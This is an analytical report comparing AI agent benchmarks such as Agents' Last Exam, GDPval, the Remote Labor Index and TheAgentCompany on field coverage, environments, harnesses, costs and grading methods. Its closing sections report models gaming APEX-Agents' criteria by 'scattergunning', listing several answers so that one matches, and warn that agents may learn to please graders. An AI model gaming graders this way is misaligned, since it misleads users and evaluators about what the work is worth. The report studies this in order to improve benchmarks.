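The combined 56.5% is also not the share of computer work that benchmarks cover. The 23 families include manual jobs, and although two of the 43 benchmarks involve physical work, most have no reason to. Wang and colleagues count 743 occupations in which at least some tasks involve a computer, whereas ALE's stricter screen kept 117 SOC codes. The two lists use slightly different units, but that can't explain a sixfold gap. The same benchmark could cover most of "computer work" or a small part of it, depending on which list is the denominator.

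Wang and colleagues found that benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a job family with 7.6% of US employment. Only 1.4% of the benchmark examples are in management, although they estimate that 88% of management work is digital. Architecture and engineering accounts for 0.7% of the examples and law for 0.3%, and they put the digital share of both at about 70%. They suspect that much of this imbalance arises because benchmark makers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and check.

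ALE fills some of these gaps. Engineering accounts for 16 of the 122 public tasks (13%) in Snorkel AI's breakdown of the later edition, v1.1. The breakdown has no separate industry group for management, though some management work may come under business and finance.

### Many fields, few tasks in each

The 122 tasks in v1.1 cover all 55 subdomains, an average of about two each. They are spread very unevenly across the 13 industry groups.

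| Industry group | Public tasks in v1.1 |
|---|---|
| Business and finance | 19 |
| Computing and mathematics | 19 |
| Health and medicine | 19 |
| Engineering | 16 |
| Physical sciences | 14 |
| Life sciences | 12 |
| Visual media | 11 |
| Psychology and neuroscience | 3 |
| Education and information | 2 |
| Law | 2 |
| Transport and safety | 2 |
| Other | 2 |
| Social sciences | 1 |

Seven groups hold 110 of the tasks, and the other six hold 12 in total. Law has two tasks, so an agent's full-pass rate there can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Given two at random, an agent that can do exactly half of all such legal tasks would fail both a quarter of the time and pass both a quarter of the time, so a buyer could easily mistake it for useless or perfect. Social science has one task, so the rate there can only be 0% or 100%.

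Nineteen tasks are much better, though still not many. An agent that can do half of all health tasks would pass between 6 and 13 of the 19 (32% to 68%) about 94% of the time. This assumes the tasks are a random sample of health work, which they are not.

A small sample also leaves out most of what a profession does. Snorkel AI's sample legal task is to work out fees from a billing register under a jurisdiction's rules. Law firms need this done correctly, but an agent that can do it could still be very bad at drafting a contract or advising a client.

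GDPval covers fewer fields by ALE's count but spreads its tasks evenly, with five public tasks for each of its 44 occupations and at least 30 for each in the full set. Five is a small sample, but no occupation is represented by a single task. ALE's full set should cover each subdomain in more depth than its public set does, since its 1,490 instances average 27 per subdomain. However, variations on one workflow add less information than separate tasks would.

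### What happens when the fields are added up

Combining results from all of a benchmark's fields into a headline score requires choosing how much each field counts. In the following example, the task counts match three industry groups in ALE v1.1, but the scores, worker counts and pay are made-up round numbers.

| Field | Tasks | Workers | Average pay | Total wages | Agent A's mean score | Agent B's mean score |
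|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 19 | 2 million | $100,000 | $200 billion | 70 | 50 |
| Law | 2 | 1 million | $150,000 | $150 billion | 50 | 60 |
| Education | 2 | 10 million | $65,000 | $650 billion | 20 | 50 |

If every task counts equally, agent A's total is (19 × 70 + 2 × 50 + 2 × 20) ÷ 23 = 63.9. If every field counts equally, it is (70 + 50 + 20) ÷ 3 = 46.7. If fields are weighted by wages, computing counts for 20% of the total, law for 15% and education for 65%, so agent A's total is 0.20 × 70 + 0.15 × 50 + 0.65 × 20 = 34.5. Agent B's totals are calculated the same way.

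| Weighting | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| By number of tasks | 63.9 | 50.9 |
| Equally by field | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| By wages | 34.5 | 51.5 |

The same results put Agent A 13 points ahead when tasks count equally and 17 points behind when they are weighted by wages. Uneven results like Agent A's are plausible. Sun and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had similar profiles across fields. Computational mathematics was among the best fields for both models, business and law averaged roughly 50 to 55, and education stayed below 25.

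Weighting by wages works badly when a large field has few tasks. In the example, 65% of the total depends on two education tasks. If agent A scored 50 points higher on one of them, its total would rise by 16 points when weighted by wages, but by only two when weighted by number of tasks. Teachers also earn much of their pay for work that no computer-based test includes. It would be better to count only the wages for digital work, using estimates like those of Wang and colleagues. Education would still need more than two tasks.

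The headline scores of all four benchmarks give each task or project the same weight. In ALE v1.1, business, computing and health therefore make up 47% of the total, and law makes up less than 2%. GDPval has the same number of public tasks for each occupation, so every occupation counts equally in its score. Wages were used to select GDPval's occupations, but they don't affect the score. The Remote Labor Index's dollar totals give more expensive projects more weight, but they reflect the prices of its 230 projects, not the size of each field.

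These totals, whatever their weights, won't much help someone deciding whether to use an agent in one profession. A law firm would learn more from reading ALE's two public legal tasks and checking whether they resemble anything its lawyers do.

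## What the agent is given to work with

A firm that finds a benchmark task much like its own work should next check what the agent had to work with. An agent with the right software and several hours to use it works under very different conditions from one with only a chat window and an attachment. ALE and TheAgentCompany put every agent in an environment built for the benchmark. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply the request and the files, and leave much of the rest of the setup to whoever runs the agent.

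### Four workplaces

Each ALE task runs on a remote virtual machine, a computer simulated by software in a data center. Sun and colleagues rent theirs from Google, usually with four virtual processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. They add a graphics card for work such as 3D rendering. Before the agent starts, a script copies in the files and opens the programs the task needs, so every agent begins from the same point.

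The machine has four folders. The agent reads its materials from "input" and finds the installed programs in "software". It must save its work in "output", the only folder it can write to. It cannot access "reference", which contains the reference output.

The agent can type shell commands (text instructions to the operating system), edit files and use any other tools its harness has, such as web search. Harnesses like Codex and Claude Code work mainly through text, so Sun and colleagues added the same 14 desktop actions to each. Five control the keyboard, six control the mouse, and the other three take a screenshot, report the cursor's position and wait. In principle these actions are enough to operate any program, since the model can find a button on a screenshot and click its coordinates. Models that can't process images, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, pass the desktop work to a second model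 that can, so their scores depend on both models. Each run has a five-hour limit.

In TheAgentCompany, the agent has a Linux workspace with a browser, a terminal and a code editor. The simulated start-up's internal websites run on free, self-hosted software: GitLab for code, ownCloud for documents, Plane for projects and RocketChat for chat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays all the agent's coworkers, based on profiles that list each one's name, role and projects. The chief technology officer, for instance, is Sarah Johnson, who oversees every technical project. Xu and colleagues checked the 41 tasks that involved these coworkers and found one run in which a coworker's behavior had caused a problem.

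GDPval provides little beyond the request and its reference files, and the agent submits once. Patwardhan and colleagues gave OpenAI's models web search and a tool for running code, with more than a hundred software packages for handling spreadsheets, documents, audio and other files. They ran Claude through its ordinary chat interface because that interface had a new feature for creating files. The launch results therefore compare OpenAI's models in a research set-up with Claude as a consumer product. That seems fair, since the aim was to give Claude its best tools, but Claude's 47.6% win-or-tie rate reflects the product as much as the model.

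The Remote Labor Index gives the agent each project's brief and input files, along with a list of file formats that evaluators can open. It doesn't require any particular environment. At launch, Mazeika and colleagues ran Manus and ChatGPT agent as finished products. Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on a remote Linux desktop with mouse, keyboard, file and shell tools, in sessions that ended after an hour by default. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked from the command line in OpenHands, where they also had AI tools for generating images, speech and video. GPT-5 was tested on both the desktop and OpenHands.

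### Control and realism

Xu and colleagues chose software they could host themselves so other researchers could rerun the same test years later. A commercial website might change its layout or close, but a copy of GitLab on the team's own server stays the same, and a script can reset it after each run. This choice makes the test somewhat less realistic, because many companies use Google Drive and Slack rather than ownCloud and RocketChat. The simulated coworkers also all run on one language model, so they behave more alike than most real staff do.

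ALE's software is closer to what professionals use, but an engineer has already installed each program and dealt with the license. The agent also doesn't have to choose which program to use. According to Snorkel AI, many tasks that need licensed software or private data stay in the private pool, so the public tasks probably lean toward software that anyone can get.

The freedom in the Remote Labor Index is realistic in another way, since a client who wants a logo rarely cares which program the freelancer used. It also lets the test keep up with new tools. But automation rates from different years may reflect different models, tools and time limits, and the percentages don't show how much each contributed. GDPval has the same problem to a lesser degree, because its tasks don't involve proprietary software and most agents can manage with a code tool and a few file converters.

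### What a poor set-up looks like

A score can be low because the model is weak or because a capable model had poor tools. Finding out which usually requires reading the logs or opening the files.

In TheAgentCompany, a welcome message popped up when agents opened ownCloud. A person would easily close it, but agents using the OpenHands harness often couldn't click the "x" and got stuck, which caused some of the failures in document tasks. OpenHands gave the model a text description of each web page instead of a picture. The other harness, OWL RolePlay, used screenshots and had less trouble with the message, although it clicked on the wrong things more often elsewhere.

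GDPval has a clearer example, because Patwardhan and colleagues fixed the problem without changing the model, and measured the difference. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. The team wrote a longer prompt telling GPT-5 to turn every page into an image and inspect it before submitting. GPT-5 then looked at its own work in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Patwardhan and colleagues attribute a five-point rise in the win rate to the prompt. But they also changed the harness, for instance by generating four versions of each deliverable and having GPT-5 choose the best, so the prompt may not account for the whole rise.

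The Remote Labor Index results are harder to interpret. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects from the command line and 0.8% with a desktop, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that current models can't yet make full use of a desktop. That may have been true in 2025, but the gap is only about two projects out of 230. The command-line set-up also included image, speech and video generators, which don't appear in the description of the desktop set-up. On a benchmark full of design and video work, those tools could easily account for the difference.

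A model can also be a bad match for an environment. Mazeika and colleagues tried a version of Gemini 2.5 that Google had trained to use computers, but it did poorly on their desktop because Google had tuned it only for web browsers, so they used the general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, instead. The specialized model's score on the desktop would have been a poor guide to what it could do in a browser.

### The desktop that agents seldom use

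Graphical software is the main tool in 34% of ALE's public tasks (about 52 of 152), but Sun and colleagues found that desktop actions made up only a small share of what most agents did. Agents usually wrote a script or ran shell commands instead, even when the task named a graphical program.

Writing a script instead of working through a program's interface may be a reasonable choice. The 3D program Blender, for example, accepts Python scripts, and an experienced animator might well use one for a repetitive job. A script is also quicker for a model than dozens of screenshots and clicks. Sun and colleagues, however, think agents fall back on improvised scripts because they lack the specialist knowledge to use the intended software.

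Each explanation could hold for some tasks. Either way, a high ALE score is weaker evidence that an agent can operate professional software than the list of programs suggests. An architecture firm whose software has no scripting interface would have to test separately whether an agent can operate it.

### How much the harness matters

Sun and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. They first ran 12 models in the same harness, OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Full-pass rates ranged from 4.3% for Grok 4.3 to 21.1% for GPT-5.5, a spread of 16.8 percentage points. They then kept the model fixed and changed the harness. GPT-5.5's rate varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses, and Claude Opus 4.7's by 7.2 points across three. They conclude that the choice of model matters roughly three times as much as the choice of harness.

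The model probably does matter more than the harness, but the spread across models is wider partly because the 12 models include cheap and fairly weak ones, while the harnesses in the calculation were all, in the team's judgment, competitive. The gap between two leading models is much smaller. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 beat its predecessor GPT-5.4 by just 0.6 points, while a change of harness moved GPT-5.5's score by 4.9 points.

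The calculation also leaves out GPT-5.4, which Sun and colleagues ran in three harnesses. The table gives full-pass rates from their main results. ALE-Claw is the team's simplified version of OpenClaw, and Cursor and Droid are commercial coding tools.

| Harness | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 24.0% | 7.2% | Not run |
| ALE-Claw | 23.0% | 11.8% | 18.4% |
| OpenClaw | 21.1% | 20.5% | 15.1% |
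| Cursor | 20.7% | Not run | 20.4% |
| Droid | 19.1% | Not run | 12.8% |
| Claude Code | Not run | Not run | 13.2% |

GPT-5.4's score varied by 13.3 points depending on the harness, nearly as much as the spread across all 12 models. Codex was the best harness for GPT-5.5 and the worst for GPT-5.4. Something may have gone wrong in GPT-5.4's Codex run, since OpenAI makes both and they would be expected to work well together. GPT-5.5 scored more than three times as high as GPT-5.4 with Codex, but about the same with OpenClaw.

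Changing the harness can also reverse a ranking. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 by six points when both ran in OpenClaw, but Opus 4.7 in Cursor finished slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 in Droid. Someone who compared only the last two scores would pick the wrong model for OpenClaw.

The harness has this much influence because it controls what the model sees. On a long job, the record of commands and results outgrows the amount of text the model can take in. The harness then deletes old results, has a model summarize earlier work and, if that isn't enough, cuts the record short. If a summary drops a detail such as the required units, the model may carry on for another hour without it. The harness also supplies standing instructions, which vary a lot. ALE-Claw's are about 65% shorter than OpenClaw's. GPT-5.5 did slightly better with ALE-Claw than with OpenClaw, and GPT-5.4 did much worse, although the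 two harnesses also differ in other ways.

Even a new version of the same harness can make scores hard to compare. Xu and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in OpenHands 0.14.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in OpenHands 0.28.1, because newer models needed the update. The rise from 24.0% to 30.3% on TheAgentCompany therefore reflects both a new model and three months or more of work on the harness, and it is unclear how much each contributed.

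Running both models in the same harness makes the comparison fairer, but every harness favors some models over others. GPT-5.4, for example, apparently worked better in OpenClaw than in Codex. When two models run in different harnesses, the choice of harness is unlikely to fully explain a 15-point gap in their ALE scores. It could fully explain a gap of about five points, so a gap that small doesn't show which model is better.

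### Time limits

ALE gives agents up to five hours for projects that took experts days or weeks. Sun and colleagues report that only 3.8% of runs reached this limit. When time runs out, the harness stops the agent and the grader marks whatever is in the output folder. Runs that reached the limit averaged 20.7 out of 100, compared with 33.2 for the others.

The time limit interrupted 3.8% of runs. If more time had brought these runs up to the average of the rest, they would have gained 12.5 points each, raising the overall mean score by only 0.5 points. The limit matters a little more on the hardest tasks, where it interrupted 6.4% of runs, and in OpenClaw, where it interrupted 5.7%, compared with 2.0% in Codex. Most agents that fail on ALE stop because they judge the task finished or give up.

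It is harder to tell whether the one-hour default time limit on the Remote Labor Index's desktop made a difference. The median project took freelancers 11.5 hours, and Mazeika and colleagues don't report how many sessions ran out of time. An hour could plausibly be too short for a project that involves rendering a long animation, because rendering takes time even if the agent works quickly.

### What a run costs

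One run of a leading agent on one ALE task costs $3 to $10 on average and takes tens of minutes to hours, according to Sun and colleagues. Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard for the first edition, which includes newer models, shows a wider range of costs, with estimates of $21 to $4,340 for the full public set. The cost per task below is that estimate divided by the set's 152 tasks.

| Agent | Full-pass rate | Mean score | Cost of the public set | Cost per task |
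|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 38.2% | 63.2 | $1,340 | $8.82 |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 34.2% | 59.3 | $1,100 | $7.24 |
| GPT-6 Sol in Codex | 32.2% | 56.5 | $318 | $2.09 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash in Claude Code | 29.6% | 55.0 | $91 | $0.60 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 25.7% | 48.7 | $4,340 | $28.55 |
| GPT-6 Luna in Codex | 25.0% | 50.9 | $21 | $0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw | 14.1% | 29.3 | $2,969 | $19.53 |
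| Grok 4.3 in OpenClaw | 4.3% | 15.8 | $80 | $0.53 |

Claude Fable 5 cost about 200 times as much as GPT-6 Luna but fully passed only one more task (39 against 38) and had a lower mean score. Snorkel AI warns that Anthropic may have served a weaker variant of Fable 5 during the test, so the results may understate the model's ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly despite its high cost, and the much cheaper Grok 4.3 did worse.

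Among OpenAI's GPT-6 models, scores rose with cost, although Astra cost more than three times as much as Sol and scored two points higher. Across all models, the relationship between cost and score is looser, partly because prices and release dates differ. Luna, for example, is newer than Fable 5. The harness also affects cost. On the same leaderboard, GPT-5.5 cost $602 in Codex, with a full-pass rate of 26.6%, and $174 in Cursor, with a rate of 21.4%.

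The other benchmarks cost about the same per task or less. On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 27 steps and $4.20 per task, while the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 40 steps and $0.60. On the Remote Labor Index, generating a deliverable cost $2.34 on average, for projects that had cost clients about $633.

On GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues report that GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the experts and 474 times as cheap. The experts averaged 404 minutes and $361, so GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes and 76 cents. These ratios ignore the person who has to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also estimate the time needed if an expert tries the model once, reviews the output and redoes the job whenever it isn't good enough:

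expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time.

Review took 109 minutes on average, and GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so the expert would still have to do the 404-minute task 61% of the time. Adding the model's 4.5 minutes gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That saves 44 minutes and makes the work 1.12 times as fast, compared with 90 times if only the model's time is counted. By the same method, the cost falls by a factor of 1.18. At these prices, it makes little difference to an employer whether the model costs 76 cents or $7. A model that won more often, or whose work was quicker to check, would save far more.

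### The comparison with Terminal-Bench

Sun and colleagues also compare ALE with Terminal-Bench, which has about 100 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench and 23.3% on ALE-CLI, the 105 public ALE tasks that run on Linux and don't require a desktop. Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard now lists Codex with GPT-5.5 at 27.1% on what appears to be the same subset. The best agent there, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, scores 34.3%.

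The comparison is good evidence that poor command-line skills aren't holding the agent back. An agent that passes 82% of a demanding terminal test can find files, install packages and run programs. The desktop doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either. Codex with GPT-5.5 fully passed 24.0% of the whole public set and 23.3% of ALE-CLI. It must therefore have passed about 12 of the 47 tasks outside that subset, or 26%, so it did no worse on the tasks that command-line agents can't attempt.

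The cause of the drop from 82% to 23.3% is much less clear, because the two tests differ in so many ways. Terminal-Bench covers six of ALE's 55 subdomains by Sun and colleagues' count, and they estimate that its tasks take minutes to hours, compared with hours to weeks for ALE's. The agent might lack knowledge of the other fields, make more mistakes on longer jobs, or score lower because the grading is stricter. To separate these explanations, somebody would have to vary one factor at a time, for example by writing short, simple terminal tasks in genomics and accounting.

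Practice could also explain part of the gap between the scores, since developers could work toward Terminal-Bench before GPT-5.5 came out, but not toward ALE. Sun and colleagues conclude that ALE-CLI is "substantially harder", which fairly describes this agent's results, but some of that difficulty may disappear once developers start training for it. They also quote the 82% on Terminal-Bench without giving the time limit or settings, and a model that varies by 4.9 points between harnesses on ALE could vary there too. The 59-point gap is far too large for such variation to explain, but the ratio between the scores doesn't mean that professional work is three and a half times as hard as terminal work.

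## How the finished work is graded

Programs do most of the grading in ALE and TheAgentCompany, while people grade the work in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. The same piece of nearly finished work could earn 85% under ALE's rules, 43% under TheAgentCompany's and nothing on the Remote Labor Index. Strict grading may partly explain why Codex with GPT-5.5 did so much worse on ALE than on Terminal-Bench.

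### ALE's gates and scores

When an agent stops work on an ALE task, a program called a grader collects the contents of the output folder and returns a score from 0 to 1. Each workflow has its own grader. Agents' Last Exam offers seven kinds of check, and most graders combine at least two.

| Deliverable | What the grader does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | Looks for an exact match | The secret code in a cybersecurity puzzle |
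| Table or set of figures | Compares each field with the reference, within a tolerance | Mold-flow results, within 1% |
| 3D shape | Measures the distance between two surfaces | A machined part |
| Image or video | Asks a vision model about it | Screenshots of a rebuilt game |
| State of a simulation or game | Runs it and compares the resulting state | A building's energy simulation |
| Written report | Has a language model apply a rubric | Part of a summary of stock research |
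| Program | Runs it on tests the agent has not seen | A data-processing pipeline |

Most graders begin with a gate, a condition the work must meet before it can score any points. If a required file is missing or won't open, the score is zero, however good the rest of the work is. Once the work passes the gate, the grader measures its quality. Sun and colleagues call this pattern "gate-and-score".

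Gates can be harsh because failing one can reduce a score to zero, whatever the quality of the rest of the work. In the orchestral transcription task, the agent must hand in a printable score, a MIDI file (which stores the notes as data) and a screenshot of the notation program. If all three are in order, pitch and rhythm count for 30% each, dynamics for 20%, and instruments and page layout for 10% each. Claude Opus 4.7 exported the MIDI file but apparently not the other two, so it scored zero and the grader never compared its notes with the reference. A music teacher would probably have given some credit for the notes, but an orchestra that needed the printed score for a rehearsal that evening might well have agreed with the zero.

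Most graders also return zero if one of their own reference files is missing. This stops a faulty set-up from inflating a score, but an agent can occasionally fail because of someone else's mistake.

### Where ALE still uses a language model

Of the workflows whose code the ALE team has published, 93.2% are graded by ordinary code alone, and 6.8% use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the work. Sun and colleagues got these figures by searching the graders' source code for calls to a judge. The 6.8% includes any workflow that uses a judge, whether the judge decides the whole mark or a small part of it.

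Snorkel AI describes ALE as using "deterministic graders, not LLM-as-a-judge", which is true of most but not all tasks. Two of the five sample tasks that Sun and colleagues describe in detail, the bird video and the singer's animation, use a vision model for part of the grading.

Sun and colleagues give three reasons for avoiding LLM judges:

1. Judge models change from one release to the next, which could silently reorder the agents on a leaderboard.
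2. A general question such as whether a result looks right is too soft to separate nearly correct work from correct work.
3. Anyone who has the agent's files can rerun a program on them without paying for a model.

The second reason matters most for the full-pass rate, which depends entirely on distinguishing correct work from nearly correct work. A benchmark team can reduce the first problem by keeping the same version of the judge, but only while its provider keeps that version available.

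When a task needs an LLM judge, its author writes narrow yes-or-no questions, and code turns the answers into a score. One easy question for the rebuilt game is whether the window has an "orange sun-like circle" in its top-left corner, which identifies the required software.

Other questions are much broader. In one task, the agent restores the missing part of a 3D object, and the model grading it is asked, "Is the whole object coherent and complete enough to pass?" This comes close to a judgment of the work in the abstract, which Sun and colleagues say the prompts never require. The model must decide what counts as complete and how much is enough, roughly as a human examiner does.

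### GDPval's expert graders

GDPval's graders see the request, the reference files and two or more unlabeled deliverables. They rank the deliverables and explain their choices in writing. Patwardhan and colleagues report that each comparison took over an hour on average. At 1,980 comparisons per model, scoring one model takes about 2,000 hours of expert time, although ranking several deliverables at once may have reduced the total.

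GDPval's comparisons were not perfectly blind. GDPval removed model names from the file names but left the contents unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. A grader who recognized a model's style could have marked it up or down, and nobody knows which happened more often.

GDPval's graders could consider style, layout and appearance as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 came first and did particularly well on appearance, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. This ranking is fair if clients care about well-designed slides, as many do. A program that checked only the figures might have put GPT-5 first.

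Because experts are expensive, OpenAI also trained a model to make the same comparisons. Its verdicts match an expert's 66% of the time, nearly as often as two experts' verdicts match each other (71%). But OpenAI does not provide automated results for every public task, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, lists a separate version called GDPval-AA v2.1 on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A score under that name may not be comparable with Claude's 47.6%, so it is worth checking who or what graded the work behind any GDPval score.

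### The Remote Labor Index's evaluators

Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index read the brief and input files, open the agent's and the freelancer's deliverables in a web browser, and grade the agent's work from 1 to 3. A 1 means the work falls short of the freelancer's and a reasonable client would reject it. A 2 means it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's and a client would accept it. A 3 means a client would accept it and it is better overall than the freelancer's. Grades 2 and 3 count as successes.

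Neither a 1 nor a 2 fits some work that a client would accept. A logo could be good enough for a client but slightly worse than the freelancer's, which rules out a 2, and the description of a 1 doesn't fit it either. Evaluators still have to choose one of the two, and for nearly finished work that choice decides the result.

Mazeika and colleagues asked evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes on each project, and the evaluators took 11.4 minutes on average. This is quick for projects that took freelancers a median of 11.5 hours. It may be enough time to notice that a video lasts eight seconds instead of eight minutes, but an evaluator could easily miss a wrong measurement in a set of architectural drawings. With three evaluators for each of 230 projects, grading one agent takes about 131 hours, a small fraction of what GDPval needs.

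Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare agents with each other. If neither agent has finished the project, the one that came closer wins. They used the results to calculate Elo ratings, the system used in chess, with the human professionals fixed at 1,000. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 411, so the ratings separate agents whose automation rates are all close to zero.

### What the agreement figures mean

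| Judgment | Reported agreement |
|---|---|
| Two GDPval experts | 71% |
| GDPval's automated grader and an expert | 66% |
| Remote Labor Index, agent against freelancer | 94.4% |
| Remote Labor Index, agent against agent | 56.9% |

Most of the difference between 94.4% and 71% agreement could come from how rarely agents succeeded. If two evaluators each independently passed a random 3% of the projects, they would both pass a project 0.09% of the time and both fail it 94.09% of the time, so they would agree on about 94% of projects by chance. For a GDPval model that wins or ties half its comparisons, two graders tossing coins would agree only 50% of the time.

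The evaluators surely did much better than chance at spotting failures such as an empty file. But the 94.4% agreement rate is weak evidence that they would agree on which deliverables were good enough. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents produce more complex work, and suggest addressing this with more experienced evaluators and longer reviews.

If 94.4% is how often pairs of evaluators agreed, the three evaluators split on about 8% of projects. In that case, averaging their verdicts instead of taking a majority vote would have raised Manus's score from 2.5% to at most slightly over 5%.

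The 56.9% agreement rate is for a choice among three answers (one agent, the other or neither), where random guesses would agree a third of the time. Evaluators picked opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases, so most disagreements were about whether to call a tie.

Agents' Last Exam (ALE) reports no comparable figure. A grading program gives the same verdict each time it checks the same files, but nobody has published how often ALE's graders agree with experts who look at those files.

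### TheAgentCompany's checkpoints

TheAgentCompany awards points for intermediate steps as well as for the result. In one software task, a program checks whether the agent has copied the code for the JanusGraph database, built it and started a server that responds to requests. In some tasks, points depend on the agent's messages to colleagues or its browsing history. An agent that finds the right answer by an unexpected route could therefore lose points that it would keep on GDPval, where graders see only the deliverable.

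Most of these checks are short Python programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet grades less structured work against a rubric or a reference output. For example, it judges whether the agent has settled an ambiguous question with the finance director. The same model plays the director and was the best agent at launch. Language models may be lenient toward work that resembles their own, but any effect is limited because code grades many of the checkpoints.

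### One machined part under four rules

ALE's machining task is useful for comparing the four rules because its scoring formula is public. The agent must plan the path a computer-controlled cutting tool will take to carve a part from a block of material. The grader first checks in the design program PowerMill whether the tool would collide with anything or cut into the part itself, and scores the task zero if it would.

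If the path is safe, the grader simulates the cutting and compares the resulting surface with the reference at 10,000 points:

score = 0.70 × (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share of points within 2.0 mm).

If 80% of the points are within 0.3 mm of the reference and 98% are within 2.0 mm, the score is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.98 = 0.56 + 0.294 = 0.854.

Points within 0.3 mm count toward both shares, so they earn full credit. The 18% of points between 0.3 and 2.0 mm away earn 30% credit, and the remaining 2% earn none. A part whose entire surface was off by 1.9 mm would probably be unusable but would still score 0.30.

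A score of 0.854 counts as 85.4 when ALE calculates the mean score, but it adds nothing to the full-pass rate because full credit requires every point on the part to be within 0.3 mm. If there were a tool collision, the part would add nothing to either measure.

None of the other benchmarks has this task, but their rules can be applied to the same part.

| Measure | Nearly complete part | Same part, with a tool collision |
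|---|---|---|
| ALE, mean score | 0.854 | 0 |
| ALE, full pass | 0 | 0 |
| TheAgentCompany, partial completion | 0.427 | 0.342, if avoiding collisions carries a fifth of the points |
| GDPval, win or tie | The share of graders who think it at least as good as the professional's | Probably the same, unless graders test the tool path |
| Remote Labor Index, automation rate | 0 or 1, by majority vote | Probably the same, unless evaluators test the tool path |

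TheAgentCompany's formula halves the points earned on an unfinished task, so 0.854 becomes 0.427. It has no general rule that one failure cancels the points earned elsewhere. If avoiding collisions were a checkpoint worth a fifth of the points, an agent that failed it and earned 85.4% of the remaining points would have 0.8 × 0.854 = 0.683, or 0.342 after halving. TheAgentCompany's formula therefore gives the safe part a lower score than ALE's mean score does, and the dangerous part a higher one.

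On GDPval, the part would probably lose to a professional's accurate one. If one of three graders missed the error or thought it trivial, the part would earn a third of a success. On the Remote Labor Index, the other two graders would outvote that one, and the part would score zero. But if the misplaced surface were on the underside and a client wouldn't mind, the part could count as a complete success.

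Human graders could easily miss the collision, because it happens while the machine is cutting and the finished shape may look fine. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators also work in a web browser rather than in PowerMill. An employer would presumably care more about a wrecked machine than about a surface 0.4 mm out of place, and only ALE's rule reliably reflects that.

### How each method goes wrong

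A grading program can pass work that a professional would reject. For example, the formula for scoring machining work ignores cutting time, so a cutting path that takes all day could score as well as one that takes an hour.

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found a similar problem in programming (METR, 2025). On 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, agents often wrote working code that the projects could not easily use as it stood, because it had too few tests, poor formatting or other quality problems. METR concluded that benchmarks with automatic scoring may overstate how useful agents are in practice. The agents dated from early 2025, but better agents don't remove this weakness in the scoring.

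Grading programs can also mark good work as wrong. In ALE's chest X-ray task, the agent's choices between competing annotations must match a hidden answer, so a radiologist who disagreed with that answer would lose the marks. The grader gives the same result every time, but that result depends on a judgment someone made when preparing the task. ALE's expert committee reviews the answers and tolerances beforehand, which should catch many mistakes but probably not all.

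Benchmark teams do miss such mistakes. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) published fixes for 28 of its 89 tasks. Most of the retested agents then scored higher, so some of their earlier failures were due to faults in the benchmark. Claude Code and Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%.

The main reason to pay human graders is that they can notice a dull logo or an unusable report without a rule that mentions either. But their cost makes it hard to retest every new model or settle doubtful verdicts. The Remote Labor Index audited every deliverable marked as successful when estimating how much agents could lower the cost of the projects, but it describes no matching audit of the failures. Auditing only the successes can lower a result but not raise it, because it removes undeserved passes without finding work that was wrongly failed.

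GDPval has only one reference deliverable per task, so an agent's result depends partly on how good that professional's work was. An average legal brief might beat a hurried lawyer's work but lose to a specialist's. These differences should largely even out over 220 tasks, but much less over the five in a single occupation. GDPval's experts were also unusually experienced, so an agent that loses to them might still match a typical employee.

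Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that they could later replace the human baseline with increasingly strong models. This would keep the test useful after agents overtake the experts, but a 50% win rate could then stand for very different work from one year to the next.

Whatever the method, an agent may also learn to please the grader instead of doing the job well.

### How APEX-Agents changed its grading

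Grading problems found after release are unusually well documented for APEX-Agents, Mercor's test in banking, consulting and law. Its graders use a list of yes-or-no criteria for each task. In *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, which covers the revised test, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report that in early July they found models raising their scores by giving several answers to questions with only one correct answer, a practice they call "scattergunning".

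Some models gained credit by reporting several answers, because the criteria checked only whether the correct information appeared somewhere in the response. If a valuation could use either a median or a mean, an agent could report both results and be sure of including the right one, though a banker would normally have to pick one. Bennett and colleagues withdrew or withheld those models' scores while revising the benchmark.

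Mercor released APEX-Agents 1.1 on September 8, 2026. Experts audited the tasks three times to make sure each had a single correct answer, and added missing details to the emails, spreadsheets and other files that agents can search. The instructions now warn agents against giving many answers in the hope that one is right, and a new LLM judge gives no credit for any criterion on which an agent hedges. The data page for the new version lists 240 tasks, down from 480 in the original, with 955 criteria.

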